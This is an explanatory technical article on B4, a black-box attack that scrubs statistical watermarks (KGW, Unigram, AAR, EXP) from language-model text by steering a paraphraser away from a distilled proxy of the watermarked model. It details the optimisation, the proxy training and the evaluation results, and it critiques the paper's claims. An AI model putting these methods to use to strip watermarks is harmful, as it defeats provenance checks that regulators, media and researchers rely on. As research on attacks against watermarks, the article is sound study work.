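# B4: a black-box attack that removes watermarks from language-model text

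## How text watermarks work and what an attacker may know

B4 is a method for removing the watermark, a hidden statistical mark that some language models leave in their text, without knowing which watermarking scheme produced it. Huang, Pu and Wan, of Peking University and UC Santa Barbara, introduced it in a November 2024 preprint, *B⁴*, and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The name refers to the four capital Bs in "Black-Box scruBBing".

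A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that depends on a secret key. Whoever holds the key can run a statistical test, called the detector, to estimate how likely it is that the model wrote at least part of a text. The idea began as a research proposal in 2022. Since August 2026, the EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites that law as the company's reason for watermarking its Claude models.

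### The green list

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving token k, with logit l_k, a probability of exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "She opened the", for example, a dozen nouns might fit. A watermarking scheme can change the probabilities, or it can replace the random numbers used in the draw with numbers computed from the key.

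KGW, named for the initials of its first three authors, changes the probabilities of the model's next token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, the key and the preceding token seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token before it samples the next one. If two candidates are equally likely and only one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green one's probability from 50% to 88%. The bonus has little effect where the model is nearly certain. If "Obama" follows "Barack" with a probability of 99%, that probability falls only to 93% when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark is therefore stronger in text where the model had several plausible choices, and a memorised passage or a line of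 code may carry hardly any of it.

The KGW detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the lists from the key and the text, and counts green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists hits green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary. For g green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green. Chance predicts 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the text has 130, z is 30/7.07 = 4.24, and a detector with its threshold at 4 flags it. Unmarked text crosses that line about 3 times in 100,000. Now suppose someone rewrites the text and the count drops to 115. Then z is 2.12, and the text passes as unmarked. It is still a little suspicious, since unmarked text scores that high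 only about once in 60. But a detector that acted on scores of 2 would accuse a lot of innocent writers.

Real watermarked texts tend to start further above the detection threshold. The 200-token samples that Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated with a bonus of 2 averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of about 8.4. To bring such a text below 4, an attacker who doesn't know the lists has to randomise the colours of slightly more than half the positions. The attacker can do this by replacing fewer than half the tokens, because each new token also reseeds the list for the token after it.

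KGW can take its seed from several preceding tokens instead of one. A longer window makes the lists harder for an observer to infer, because they would have to tabulate which tokens tend to follow each combination. It also makes the watermark more fragile, since if the seed uses five tokens, changing one token changes the lists at the next five positions. Huang and colleagues used a one-token window in their tests for robustness.

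Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) removed the window in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Their scheme, Unigram, draws one green list from the key and uses it at every position. The bonus and the z-test stay as in KGW. An edit can change only the colour of the token it touches, and Zhao and colleagues proved the scheme twice as robust to edits as KGW. But because the same words get the bonus everywhere, someone who reads enough output may learn to guess the list. They conceded this, but argued that turning the guess into a useful attack would be surprisingly hard without access to the original, unmarked model.

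### Keyed random numbers

AAR and EXP leave the model's probabilities unchanged but change the source of randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed AAR during a year at OpenAI and described it to students in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He never published a paper on it because, as he recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the field had absorbed the scheme and moved on by the time he sat down to write one.

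In AAR, the key and the last few tokens determine a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model then picks the token with the smallest value of −log(u)/p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose "river" has p = 0.8 and u = 0.5, while "canal" has p = 0.2 and u = 0.9. Their values are 0.87 and 0.53, so the model writes "canal". Averaged over all the numbers the key might have produced, each token is chosen with probability p, so a reader notices nothing. But the key holder can recompute the numbers and see that those of the chosen tokens are unusually close to 1.

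AAR's weakness is that the same few tokens always lead to the same numbers, so it repeatedly favours certain word sequences. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) clearly saw this effect when they asked a language model for a list of 20 films. Their own scheme, EXP, uses the same picking rule but takes its numbers from a long secret sequence fixed in advance. Each text starts at a random point in the sequence and advances one entry per token, whatever the words are.

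An EXP detector isn't given the text's starting position in the random sequence, so it slides the text along the sequence to find the stretch that fits best, allowing for insertions and deletions. It then checks whether freshly drawn random sequences fit equally well. One surviving block of the original text can be enough for detection. With two of their three models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect the watermark at the 1% significance level from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. The third, Alpaca-7B, answered ordinary user instructions, which leave less choice of wording. Only about a quarter of its answers were detectable at that level, and paraphrasing weakened its watermark more.

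### Scrubbing, and what the attacker has to work with

Random edits are a mild test of a watermark because a real attacker edits with a purpose. Scrubbing means rewriting a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping its meaning. Spoofing means producing a text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. B4 is a scrubbing attack, although its main component, a small proxy model trained on the victim model's output, draws partly on earlier work on spoofing.

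The obvious way to remove a watermark is to have another language model paraphrase the text. Aaronson granted in his 2022 lecture that this defeats his scheme. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied, in effect, that an attacker gains little by this, because the paraphraser is presumably weaker than the watermarked model and makes the text worse, and someone with an equally strong model could have used it to write the text in the first place. This is a fair point about composing an essay or a program from scratch, but it is less convincing about rewording an existing one, which a much smaller model can often do passably.

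Huang and colleagues compared B4 with three kinds of paraphrasing. In the simplest, a general language model rewords the text once. Recursive paraphrasing, which they credit to Sadasivan and colleagues, rewords the text chunk by chunk, several times. Fewer of the original tokens survive each round, but the meaning may drift. DIPPER, by Krishna and colleagues, is a dedicated paraphrase model tuned to get machine-written text past detectors. All three methods remove a watermark as a by-product of changing words. They use no information about the watermark and can easily put back a phrase that carries it.

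More targeted attacks existed before B4, but they required more knowledge or access. According to Huang and colleagues, Wu and Chandrasekaran assumed that the victim uses KGW. Jovanović and colleagues estimated KGW's green lists from token frequencies, which required knowing the length of the seeding window. Zhang and colleagues used integer programming to recover the list and needed the victim's full vocabulary and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Pang and colleagues relied on access to a detector. The B4 paper uses "grey-box" to describe attackers who know the type of watermark and sometimes its settings.

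B4 assumes a black-box attacker targeting a proprietary model behind a paid interface. The attacker can send the model prompts and collect its answers, and knows that some watermark is present but not which type. The attacker also has no detector, so cannot check whether a rewrite has worked. Huang and colleagues argue that the knowledge earlier attacks relied on is "virtually unattainable" in practice, and that their own setting is the realistic one.

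### Can an outsider identify the scheme?

Six months before the B4 preprint, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) showed that queries alone can reveal a good deal about the type of watermark. It introduced a separate test for each of three families of schemes, using only the model's text answers.

The test for the red-green family, which includes KGW, has the model finish a short sentence with one of four fruit names, and varies the verb at the start and the digits just before the gap. An unmarked model may prefer one fruit, but that preference should hardly depend on the digits. Under KGW it does, because the digits seed the list. The test for schemes like EXP counts distinct answers to one repeated prompt. A secret sequence with n entries has only n starting places, so the model can give at most n different answers. With 256 entries,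 the length Huang and colleagues chose for EXP, the test's formula predicts about 251 distinct answers in 1,000 tries, where an unmarked model would give close to 1,000. A third test, for schemes that switch the watermark off when a context repeats, compares answers in new and repeated contexts.

In the main experiments, each test gave a positive result only for the watermark family it targets. Gloaguen and colleagues put the average cost at under $3 for the red-green test and well under a dollar for the others. These results cast doubt on the assumption that outsiders cannot learn which type of watermark a model uses. However, the red-green test looks for preferences that change with context, so it would probably miss Unigram, whose fixed list favors the same words in every context, just as a model's own preferences might. The three tests also found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini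 1.0 Pro, so the experiments did not show how well they would work on a commercial model that had one.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 none of ten versions of the red-green test detected a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic states is watermarked. Experiments on an open model pointed to one possible reason. Claude's scheme is a version of SynthID-Text, a descendant of AAR that leaves repeated contexts unmarked. If the software counts the prompt as part of the history, the digits that the test makes the model copy count as repeats, so the watermark is off where the test measures it. Whether Claude works this way is unknown.

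In a redesigned test, the model assembled a long number itself. Fable's word preferences swung by 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the number's last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two sibling models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed beforehand. An unwatermarked open model also produced a swing of 0.59. Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic had begun to list both siblings as watermarked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's swing rose from 0.12 to 0.47, in a pattern much like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5's barely changed. A watermark is the most likely explanation for these results, though an attacker would have needed tens of thousands of queries to gather this evidence.

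An attacker targeting Claude would not need to pay to identify the type of watermark, because Anthropic named it in August 2026. The key and the settings remain secret, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is open only to eligible organisations such as regulators, the media and independent researchers. An attacker on Claude today therefore falls between the two threat models, knowing the type and little else. "Virtually unattainable" is too strong a description for the type of scheme, but much closer to accurate for its settings. The black-box assumption is still useful for testing, because if an attack works without knowing the type, a provider can't protect against it by keeping the type secret or switching to another.

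## How B4 computes a rewrite

B4 assigns a probability to each possible rewording of a watermarked text, then generates one of them, token by token, according to those probabilities. Huang and colleagues call this distribution Q. They want texts drawn from Q to keep the original's meaning while resembling the victim model's watermarked output as little as possible, and they measure both requirements with KL divergence.

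### The optimization problem

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions Q and P over texts,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y) / P(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible text y. To estimate it, one could draw many texts from Q and average the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under Q than under P. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, and it becomes very large if Q often produces texts that are nearly impossible under P. The order of the two also matters. Suppose a token can only be green or red, Q gives each colour 50%, and P gives green 88%. Then KL(Q‖P) is 0.43, using natural logarithms, while KL(P‖Q) is 0.33.

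B4 compares Q with two other distributions. The watermark distribution, P_w, consists of the probabilities with which the watermarked victim model produces texts. The fidelity distribution, P_f, gives each text a probability proportional to how similar it is in meaning to the original. The problem is then to choose Q so as to

maximize KL(Q‖P_w) subject to KL(Q‖P_f) ≤ ε.

The attacker sets ε. When ε is zero, Q has to equal P_f, and larger values let the rewrite differ more from the original. The attacker doesn't need to know the watermarking scheme because the problem contains no green lists or keyed random numbers. Any watermark has to make some texts more likely than others. Even AAR and EXP do so once the key is fixed, although they preserve the model's probabilities on average over all keys.

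The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, Λ, on each unit of divergence from P_f and look for the Q at which no small change helps. For every text y this gives the condition

−(log(Q/P_w) + 1) + Λ(log(Q/P_f) + 1) + constant = 0,

where the constant keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for Q, and writing λ for 1/Λ, gives

Q(y) = (1/Z) · P_f(y)^(1/(1−λ)) · P_w(y)^(−λ/(1−λ)).

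Z is a normalizing constant, and λ is the value between 0 and 1 that makes KL(Q‖P_f) equal to ε. The final formula is right, but the paper's appendix uses λ for the Lagrange multiplier in one line and for its reciprocal in the next, so following the algebra literally gives different exponents. The formula gives a global optimum, although Huang and colleagues claim only a local one. When the multiplier Λ is above 1, the Lagrangian is convex and has only one minimum, so no other Q within the limit does better.

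The formula is easier to read in logarithms:

log Q = log P_f + (λ/(1−λ)) · (log P_f − log P_w) + constant.

B4 starts from the fidelity distribution and adds a correction that favours texts that are more likely under P_f than under P_w. The correction has a weight of 0 at λ = 0, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 9 at λ = 0.9. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) had already given a general theory of this kind of subtraction. It combined language models by minimizing a weighted sum of KL divergences, and allowed negative weights to steer a model away from something, such as a formal style, as B4 steers a paraphrase away from a watermark.

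### The green share in theory and in practice

Suppose the victim uses KGW with a bonus of 2, and P_f equals the victim's distribution before watermarking. At a step where green tokens hold half the probability, the watermark raises their share to 88%. With λ = 0.5, B4 squares P_f and divides by P_w. The result is P_f with a bonus of −2 on green tokens, which lowers their share to 12%. This distribution has a divergence of 0.33 from P_f and 1.52 from P_w, whereas P_f itself has a divergence of 0.43 from P_w.

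B4 would remove more green tokens than necessary here, since plain sampling from P_f would already lower the green share to 50%. At 12%, a 200-token text would have about 24 green tokens, nearly 11 standard deviations below chance. KGW's detector tests only for a surplus of green tokens, so it would not flag the text. A key holder who also tested for a deficit would easily spot the anomaly.

In practice P_f doesn't look like this, because a paraphrase reuses words from the marked text and those words tend to be green. Even an ideal P_f, defined by similarity, gives high probability to marked wording, because no text is closer in meaning to the original than the original itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that a paraphrase escapes the watermark entirely only if it repeats none of the original's n-grams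 (short runs of tokens), and a single long word can be such a run. Little of the watermark has to survive for a detector to find it. By their formula, if 60% of tokens are green instead of 50%, a detector with a threshold of 4 is expected to flag the text after 400 tokens, or after 1,600 if 55% are green.

The correction is meant to remove this remaining bias. If copying leaves the paraphraser with half the victim's bias, equivalent to a bonus of 1, its green share is 73%, and λ = 0.5 brings that share back to exactly 50%. If the paraphraser copies more, the attacker needs a larger λ. If its bias toward green is as strong as the victim's, no λ will remove it, because the difference between P_f and P_w no longer points toward red.

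That difference also reflects a lot besides the watermark, because P_f depends on the original text and P_w doesn't. A name in the original, such as "Rotterdam", may have a probability of 90% under P_f and 0.1% under P_w. The correction then makes the name even more likely, whether it is green or red. This helps preserve the meaning, but it leaves the watermark in the words a paraphraser is most likely to keep. The correction works better where several words would fit. Suppose the paraphraser would choose "harbour" (green) with probability 60% and "port" (red) with probability 40%, and the victim without its watermark would be equally likely to use either. With λ = 0.5, the correction lowers the probability of "harbour" to 23%.

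### Distance from the watermark is not enough

Maximum distance from P_w does not guarantee evading the detector, although Huang and colleagues justify their objective by calling it a "sufficient condition". KL divergence measures how unusual the text is for the watermarked model, whereas the detector only counts green tokens. If Q always picked the rarest green token available, with a probability of one in a million under P_w, its divergence from P_w would be 13.8 per token, about nine times what B4 achieved in the example above. But all of its tokens would be green, and 200 of them would give a z-score of 14.1.

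What matters is whether a text is likelier under P_w than under the victim's unmarked distribution, which I'll write P_0 here for short. The most powerful test for telling the two apart uses the logarithm of P_w/P_0, and for texts drawn from Q its average is

KL(Q‖P_0) − KL(Q‖P_w).

An attacker wants this number to be low. Moving Q away from P_w helps only if Q doesn't move equally far from P_0. The rare green token fails because it is even rarer in unmarked text, so the difference is +0.57 per token. In the earlier example, which has a green share of 12%, the difference is −1.20.

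B4 directly limits KL(Q‖P_f) rather than KL(Q‖P_0), which keeps the rewrite close to unmarked text only insofar as P_f resembles unmarked text. So besides preserving the original's meaning, the fidelity constraint also keeps the rewrite close to ordinary language, a function the paper's argument leaves out. A paraphrase model does this reasonably well because it was trained on ordinary text, but every phrase it copies from the marked original weakens the guarantee.

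### One token at a time

The formula for Q applies to whole texts, and nobody can sum over all possible texts to find Z. B4 therefore applies the formula to one token at a time. At each step, it solves for a new λ that makes that step's divergence from P_f equal ε.

B4 aims for the same divergence at every step, whereas the original problem limits only the divergence over the whole text, which is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A limit on the total would let Q change a lot where many wordings fit and almost nothing where only one does. For example, the name "Obama" after "Barack" might have a probability of 99% under P_f and, if it is green, 99.9% under P_w. To reach a divergence of 0.33 at this step, B4 has to lower the name's probability to 83%, so it would write something else about one time in six to avoid a single green token. If the name were red, the correction would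 raise its probability instead. That probability could rise only from 99% to 100%, a divergence of 0.01, so no λ could reach the target.

To save computation, Huang and colleagues also offer a variant that fixes λ instead of solving for it. This variant is also closer to the whole-text formula, which has only one λ. With λ fixed at 0.5, the green "Obama" would keep a probability of 91%.

Even with a single λ, weighting whole texts and weighting one token at a time are still not equivalent. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give a small example that applies to B4 if P_w is the same for all texts, so that λ = 0.5 squares P_f. There are two tokens, a and b, and the two-token texts aa, ab, ba and bb have relative weights of 0, 40, 25 and 25. Squaring the weights of whole texts gives 1,600 to those that begin with a and 625 + 625 = 1,250 to those that begin with b, so a is the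 more likely first token. Squaring one token at a time squares the totals instead, 40 for a and 50 for b, so b is more likely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the token-by-token version lacks a factor for each token that reflects how likely its continuations are.

In real models, multiplying probabilities step by step can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the two methods using the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to completions of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The step-by-step method gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because an opening like "a" suits both prompts. The researchers then scored the same completions with a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores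 had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-text products and 0.09 with the step-by-step products.

B4 therefore chooses each token without considering how it affects later ones. Under KGW, a true whole-text solution might accept a green token because it reseeds the list and makes the next word, which the meaning requires, red. B4 can't plan like this when it sets the probabilities. However, Huang and colleagues generate text with beam search, which allows some planning because it keeps several partial texts and compares their running scores.

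### The two proxies

An attacker can compute neither P_w nor P_f, so B4 replaces each with a proxy, a model that the attacker can run.

The proxy for P_f is a paraphrase model that reads the marked text and gives probabilities for each next token of the rewrite. B4 therefore measures fidelity as closeness to what this model would have written, not similarity of meaning. The constraint favors keeping the paraphraser's mistakes, and it counts a good rewording as a deviation if the paraphraser gives it a low probability. The same model, used alone, is one of the baselines in the B4 experiments, so any advantage over that baseline has to come from the correction.

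For P_w, the proxy is a small open model trained on the victim's answers, a process called distillation. The training minimizes

−Σ log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

summed over all tokens in the collected answers, where p is the proxy's probability for the token that the victim actually wrote. With enough data, this is equivalent to minimizing KL(P_w‖proxy). The small model picks up the victim's habits, including those that come from the watermark, and nobody has to tell it what to look for.

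In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that this works. They trained a student model on watermarked text from a teacher, then had the student write without any watermarking software. In many cases the detector still found the watermark. The table gives the median p-value for 200-token texts. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high. A model with no watermark has a median of 0.5. KGW and Unigram used a bonus of 2.

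| Scheme | Preceding tokens in the seed | Watermarked teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| KGW | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KGW | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| AAR | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| AAR | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| AAR | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

The student learned Unigram's fixed list almost perfectly. With longer seeding windows, it saw each combination of tokens less often, and its watermark was weaker. The student also learned EXP, with a median p-value of 1 in 10,000, the lowest the test could produce. Gu and colleagues found no sign that learning levelled off as they added data, so a weak result in the table may partly reflect too little training. Some newer schemes are designed to use a pattern that a student cannot learn at all.

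These results suggest that the B4 experiments used conditions that favoured the attack. Huang and colleagues chose a one-token window for KGW and AAR, which makes these watermarks easier to distill than any other setting except no window at all.

Gu and colleagues also tested a student whose tokenizer differed from its teacher's, and it learned KGW with a one-token window nearly as well (median p-value 4 × 10⁻⁶). This matters for B4 because its proxies need not share the victim's vocabulary. They must share one with each other, since the formula divides one model's probability for a token by the other's. In another experiment, half of the training texts were watermarked with one key and half with another. The student learned both watermarks, but each less strongly, and Gu and colleagues suggest mixing keys as a possible defence.

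A student model used for spoofing has to write well. B4 uses its student only to supply the probabilities to steer away from, so a student that writes clumsily may still be good enough.

A proxy also avoids a problem with using the exact P_w. Under AAR, the key, the prompt and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so the exact P_w gives every other token a probability of zero. Any Q that gives one of those other tokens a positive probability would be infinitely far from P_w, and the formula would divide by zero. A trained proxy avoids this by giving every token at least a tiny probability.

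### The approximation error adjustment

Tiny probabilities also cause problems, because distillation teaches the proxy much less about tokens that don't appear in the victim's answers than about those that do. Huang and colleagues give the example of a green token in Unigram that never appears in the training data. The victim's watermark makes this token more likely, but the proxy hasn't learned that, so it gives B4 no signal to avoid the token.

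Dividing by the proxy's probability makes such errors worse. Suppose an odd token has a probability of 0.001 under the paraphraser and 0.000001 under the proxy. With λ = 0.5, its weight is 0.001²/0.000001 = 1. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 under both models gets a weight of 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. B4 would give the odd token twice the weight of the sensible one, even though the proxy had little data to estimate the odd token's probability.

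The approximation error adjustment removes the correction where the proxy seems to have learned nothing. At each step, B4 compares the small model's probabilities before and after distillation. If a token's probability changed by less than a threshold, B4 uses the paraphraser's probability for that token and ignores P_w. In the example, the odd token's weight falls from 1 to 0.001.

The threshold is 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, or 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Because the rule uses the absolute change in probability and not the ratio, it exempts every token whose probability was below the threshold both before and after training, even if distillation made the token ten times more likely. The rule is crude, but it covers the cases where the division is most dangerous. It doesn't distinguish larger changes caused by the watermark from those caused by the victim's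 style, and B4 steers away from both.

The adjustment modifies the existing solution without solving the optimization problem again. Leaving some tokens out of KL(Q‖P_w) changes the conditions the best Q must satisfy, including how much total probability the exempt tokens should get relative to the rest. The published formula combines the two kinds of weight without the constants that would determine this split.

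## What the authors measured

Huang, Pu and Wan tested B4 on three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, which stood in for a proprietary model. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They paired each model with each of the four watermarks, for 12 settings in total. In each setting, the watermarked model continued snippets of news-like web text, and the researchers kept 100 responses of 200 tokens each for the attacks to rewrite.

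They also collected 200,000 watermarked responses per setting to train the proxy for the watermark distribution. The prompts for both sets came from C4, a large collection of web pages, so the proxy learned from text much like the text it was later used on. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) evaluated their attack on datasets it had not learned from. Without a similar test of B4, it's hard to know how well a proxy trained on web pages would help remove watermarks from essays or emails.

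Huang and colleagues compared B4 with plain paraphrasing, recursive paraphrasing and DIPPER. The first two used the same paraphrase model as B4. They ran every method at several strengths, with eleven values of ε for B4 and nine levels of word change for DIPPER. DIPPER can also reorder content, but Huang and colleagues list no settings that use this. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), who made DIPPER, found in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that reordering helps. In their test on GPT-2, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 69% of texts when DIPPER had changed only words, and 57% when it had also reordered content. The comparison may therefore slightly overstate B4's lead over DIPPER.

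### Two scores and a trade-off curve

P-SP measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2021), in *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale*, describe the model behind it. The model stores a vector for each word piece and averages these vectors over a text. The score for texts s and t is

P-SP(s, t) = cos(g(s), g(t)),

where g is the average vector and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The B4 paper multiplies the score by 100. For scale, Krishna and colleagues found an average of 76 for pairs of human paraphrases, taken from different translations of the same novels, and 9 for random paragraphs from the same book. A rewrite with a P-SP of 70 is thus slightly further from its original than one translator's version of a passage typically is from another's.

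P-SP averages over the tokens in a text, so it ignores word order. "The landlord owes the tenant money" and "The tenant owes the landlord money" would get a perfect 100. Dropping a "not" from a 200-token text would also barely change the score. P-SP therefore detects a change of subject better than a reversed claim. It also doesn't measure fluency, which could easily suffer when B4 steers the paraphraser away from common wordings.

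The second score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher on the detector than a randomly chosen unmarked one. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for one that guesses at random. After an attack, the rewritten texts replace the watermarked ones in this comparison, so a successful attack should lower the AUC towards 50%.

Stronger rewriting lowers both P-SP and AUC, so a single pair of scores is a poor basis for comparing methods. Huang and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, with one point for each strength setting. The points that no other point beats on both scores form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. They summarised this curve with AUC@f, the lowest AUC a method reaches while keeping P-SP at or above f.

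An AUC describes a whole set of texts, so the P-SP that goes with it must also be a summary, presumably the mean. Some individual rewrites may therefore score well below f. Jovanović and colleagues were stricter, counting a rewrite as a success only if it evaded the detector and its own P-SP was at least 70.

AUC@f also scores each method at its best setting, selected afterward using detector scores that a black-box attacker never sees. This matters less for B4 than for plain paraphrasing, where the choice is among a dozen prompts. B4's AUC fell smoothly as ε rose, so an attacker could raise ε until P-SP, which anyone can compute, fell to the lowest acceptable level.

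### B4 against its best rival

The table shows AUC@f for B4, followed by the best result from any of the three competing methods. A lower AUC@f is better for the attacker, at least down to 50.

| Scheme and minimum P-SP | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, 70 | 68.67 / 82.80 | 30.19 / 59.77 | 26.77 / 65.16 |
| Unigram, 80 | 89.41 / 91.48 | 80.91 / 79.45 | 54.04 / 79.47 |
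| KGW, 70 | 62.38 / 71.67 | 49.11 / 67.14 | 47.53 / 72.28 |
| KGW, 80 | 69.24 / 74.06 | 66.12 / 76.88 | 70.19 / 75.72 |
| AAR, 70 | 82.69 / 82.99 | 80.60 / 87.37 | 71.15 / 85.93 |
| EXP, 80 | 69.37 / 75.71 | 75.23 / 78.70 | 68.66 / 74.34 |

Huang and colleagues compared B4 with the baselines at two P-SP levels in each of 12 settings, and in their full results B4 is best in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Unigram on Llama-3-70B at the higher P-SP level, 80, where recursive paraphrasing beats it, 79.45 to 80.91. They write that B4 "outperforms baselines across all settings", which is true at the lower P-SP level.

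B4's lead averages about 12 points over the 24 comparisons but varies a lot, and for AAR on Llama-2-7B at 70 it is only 0.3. With 100 rewrites and an equal number of unmarked texts, an AUC between 70 and 80 has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. In five comparisons, including the one B4 lost, the gap is smaller than that and could be chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used more than 500 texts of each kind for their AUC measurements, which cuts the error by more than half. Still, several of B4's gaps exceed 20 points, so chance can hardly explain its overall lead.

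The largest improvement in "attack success rate" reported in the paper is 68.13%. This matches the relative fall in AUC from 84.00 with plain paraphrasing to 26.77 with B4, for Unigram on Qwen2-72B at a P-SP of 70. AUC is not a success rate, so the figure does not mean that an additional 68% of texts escaped detection. Plain paraphrasing was also the weakest of the three rival attacks in this comparison. Against the strongest, recursive paraphrasing, the relative fall is 59%.

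The two numbers behind the 68% also come from rewrites of different fidelity. Plain paraphrasing has an AUC of 84.00 at both P-SP levels, so its best rewrites already had a P-SP of 80 or more. B4's AUC is 54.04 when P-SP must be at least 80, so its rewrites with an AUC of 26.77 must have had a lower P-SP. If both methods must meet that level, the relative fall is still large, at 36%, or 32% against recursive paraphrasing.

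### Which watermark is easiest to remove

Huang and colleagues rank Unigram as the easiest scheme for B4 to remove, followed by EXP and KGW, with AAR the hardest. They suggest that watermarks are easier to remove when a proxy can learn them easily, as with Unigram, whose green list never changes.

Unigram's ranking on Qwen2-72B does not hold for every model. At a P-SP of 80, Unigram is harder to remove than KGW and EXP on both Llama models. The gap is wide on Llama-2-7B, where the AUC after B4's attack is 89.41 for Unigram and about 69 for the other two. On that model, Unigram is also harder to remove than KGW at a P-SP of 70.

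Unigram's greater robustness to edits probably explains the reversal, since robustness matters most when an attacker has to keep much of the original wording. Unigram's fixed list of green words becomes a weakness only when B4 is free to replace many of them. Poor learning by the proxy is an unlikely cause, at least on Llama-3-70B, because the detector found the Unigram watermark in the proxy's own text with an AUC of about 99.

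AAR is the hardest scheme to remove at 70 on all three models. Huang and colleagues point out that a proxy has to learn how AAR's sampling depends on the preceding tokens, but this may not be the main reason, because Gu and colleagues' student model learned AAR well when the window was short. AAR's signal was also far stronger than KGW's before the attack, so removing the same proportion of each watermark would leave more of AAR's.

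### Scores below 50

In four of the 24 comparisons, B4 pushes the AUC below 50, meaning that its rewrites tend to score lower on the detector than unmarked text. For KGW on the two larger models, the scores are 49.11 and 47.53, too close to 50 to mean much. The Unigram scores are much lower, at 30.19 and 26.77. No rival method got below 59.77 in any setting, as one would expect from methods that dilute a watermark without information about its pattern. Scores as low as B4's on Unigram are good evidence that its correction works against the watermark and doesn't just make the paraphraser change more words.

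AUC@f values below 50 may be a problem for the attacker. A lower AUC@f counts as better even below 50, but a text is best hidden at 50, where it looks like any other unmarked text. Huang and colleagues did not test a detector that flags unusually low scores as well as high ones, so any claim about what it would find is an inference from their numbers.

Reversing the detector's scores would turn B4's AUC of 26.77 into 73.23. That is higher than the 65.16 left by recursive paraphrasing, so a key holder who expected this kind of attack could distinguish B4's rewrites from unmarked text more easily than recursive paraphrases. A single rewrite would still be hard to detect. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 26.77 puts the average rewrite 0.9 standard deviations below unmarked text, or at about 94 green tokens out of 200, compared with the 100 expected by chance. A two-sided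 test with thresholds at 4 and −4 would flag roughly one such rewrite in 1,000. But if someone submitted 100 of them, the combined count would be almost nine standard deviations below the count expected by chance.

The attacker could avoid this with a smaller ε, which would also preserve more of the meaning. On Qwen2-72B, the setting that keeps P-SP at 80 has an AUC of 54.04, close to the ideal of 50. But without a detector, the attacker can't tell which setting gives an AUC of 50.

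### Ablations, proxies and cost

Huang and colleagues also switched off the approximation error adjustment, which corrects for tokens the proxy has learned nothing about. B4 did worse without it, especially at large values of ε. For Unigram on Llama-3-70B, raising ε beyond a certain point made the rewrites both less faithful and easier to detect. The adjustment restored the normal trade-off between faithfulness and detectability. The faster variant, which fixes λ instead of solving for it at each token, performed about as well as the full method.

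The experiments don't distinguish between the effects of steering away from the watermark and steering away from the victim's style. A useful control would be a proxy trained on the same victim with its watermark switched off, which would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding the victim's usual wording. The Unigram scores below 50 partly make up for the lack of this control, but there is no comparable evidence for AAR or EXP.

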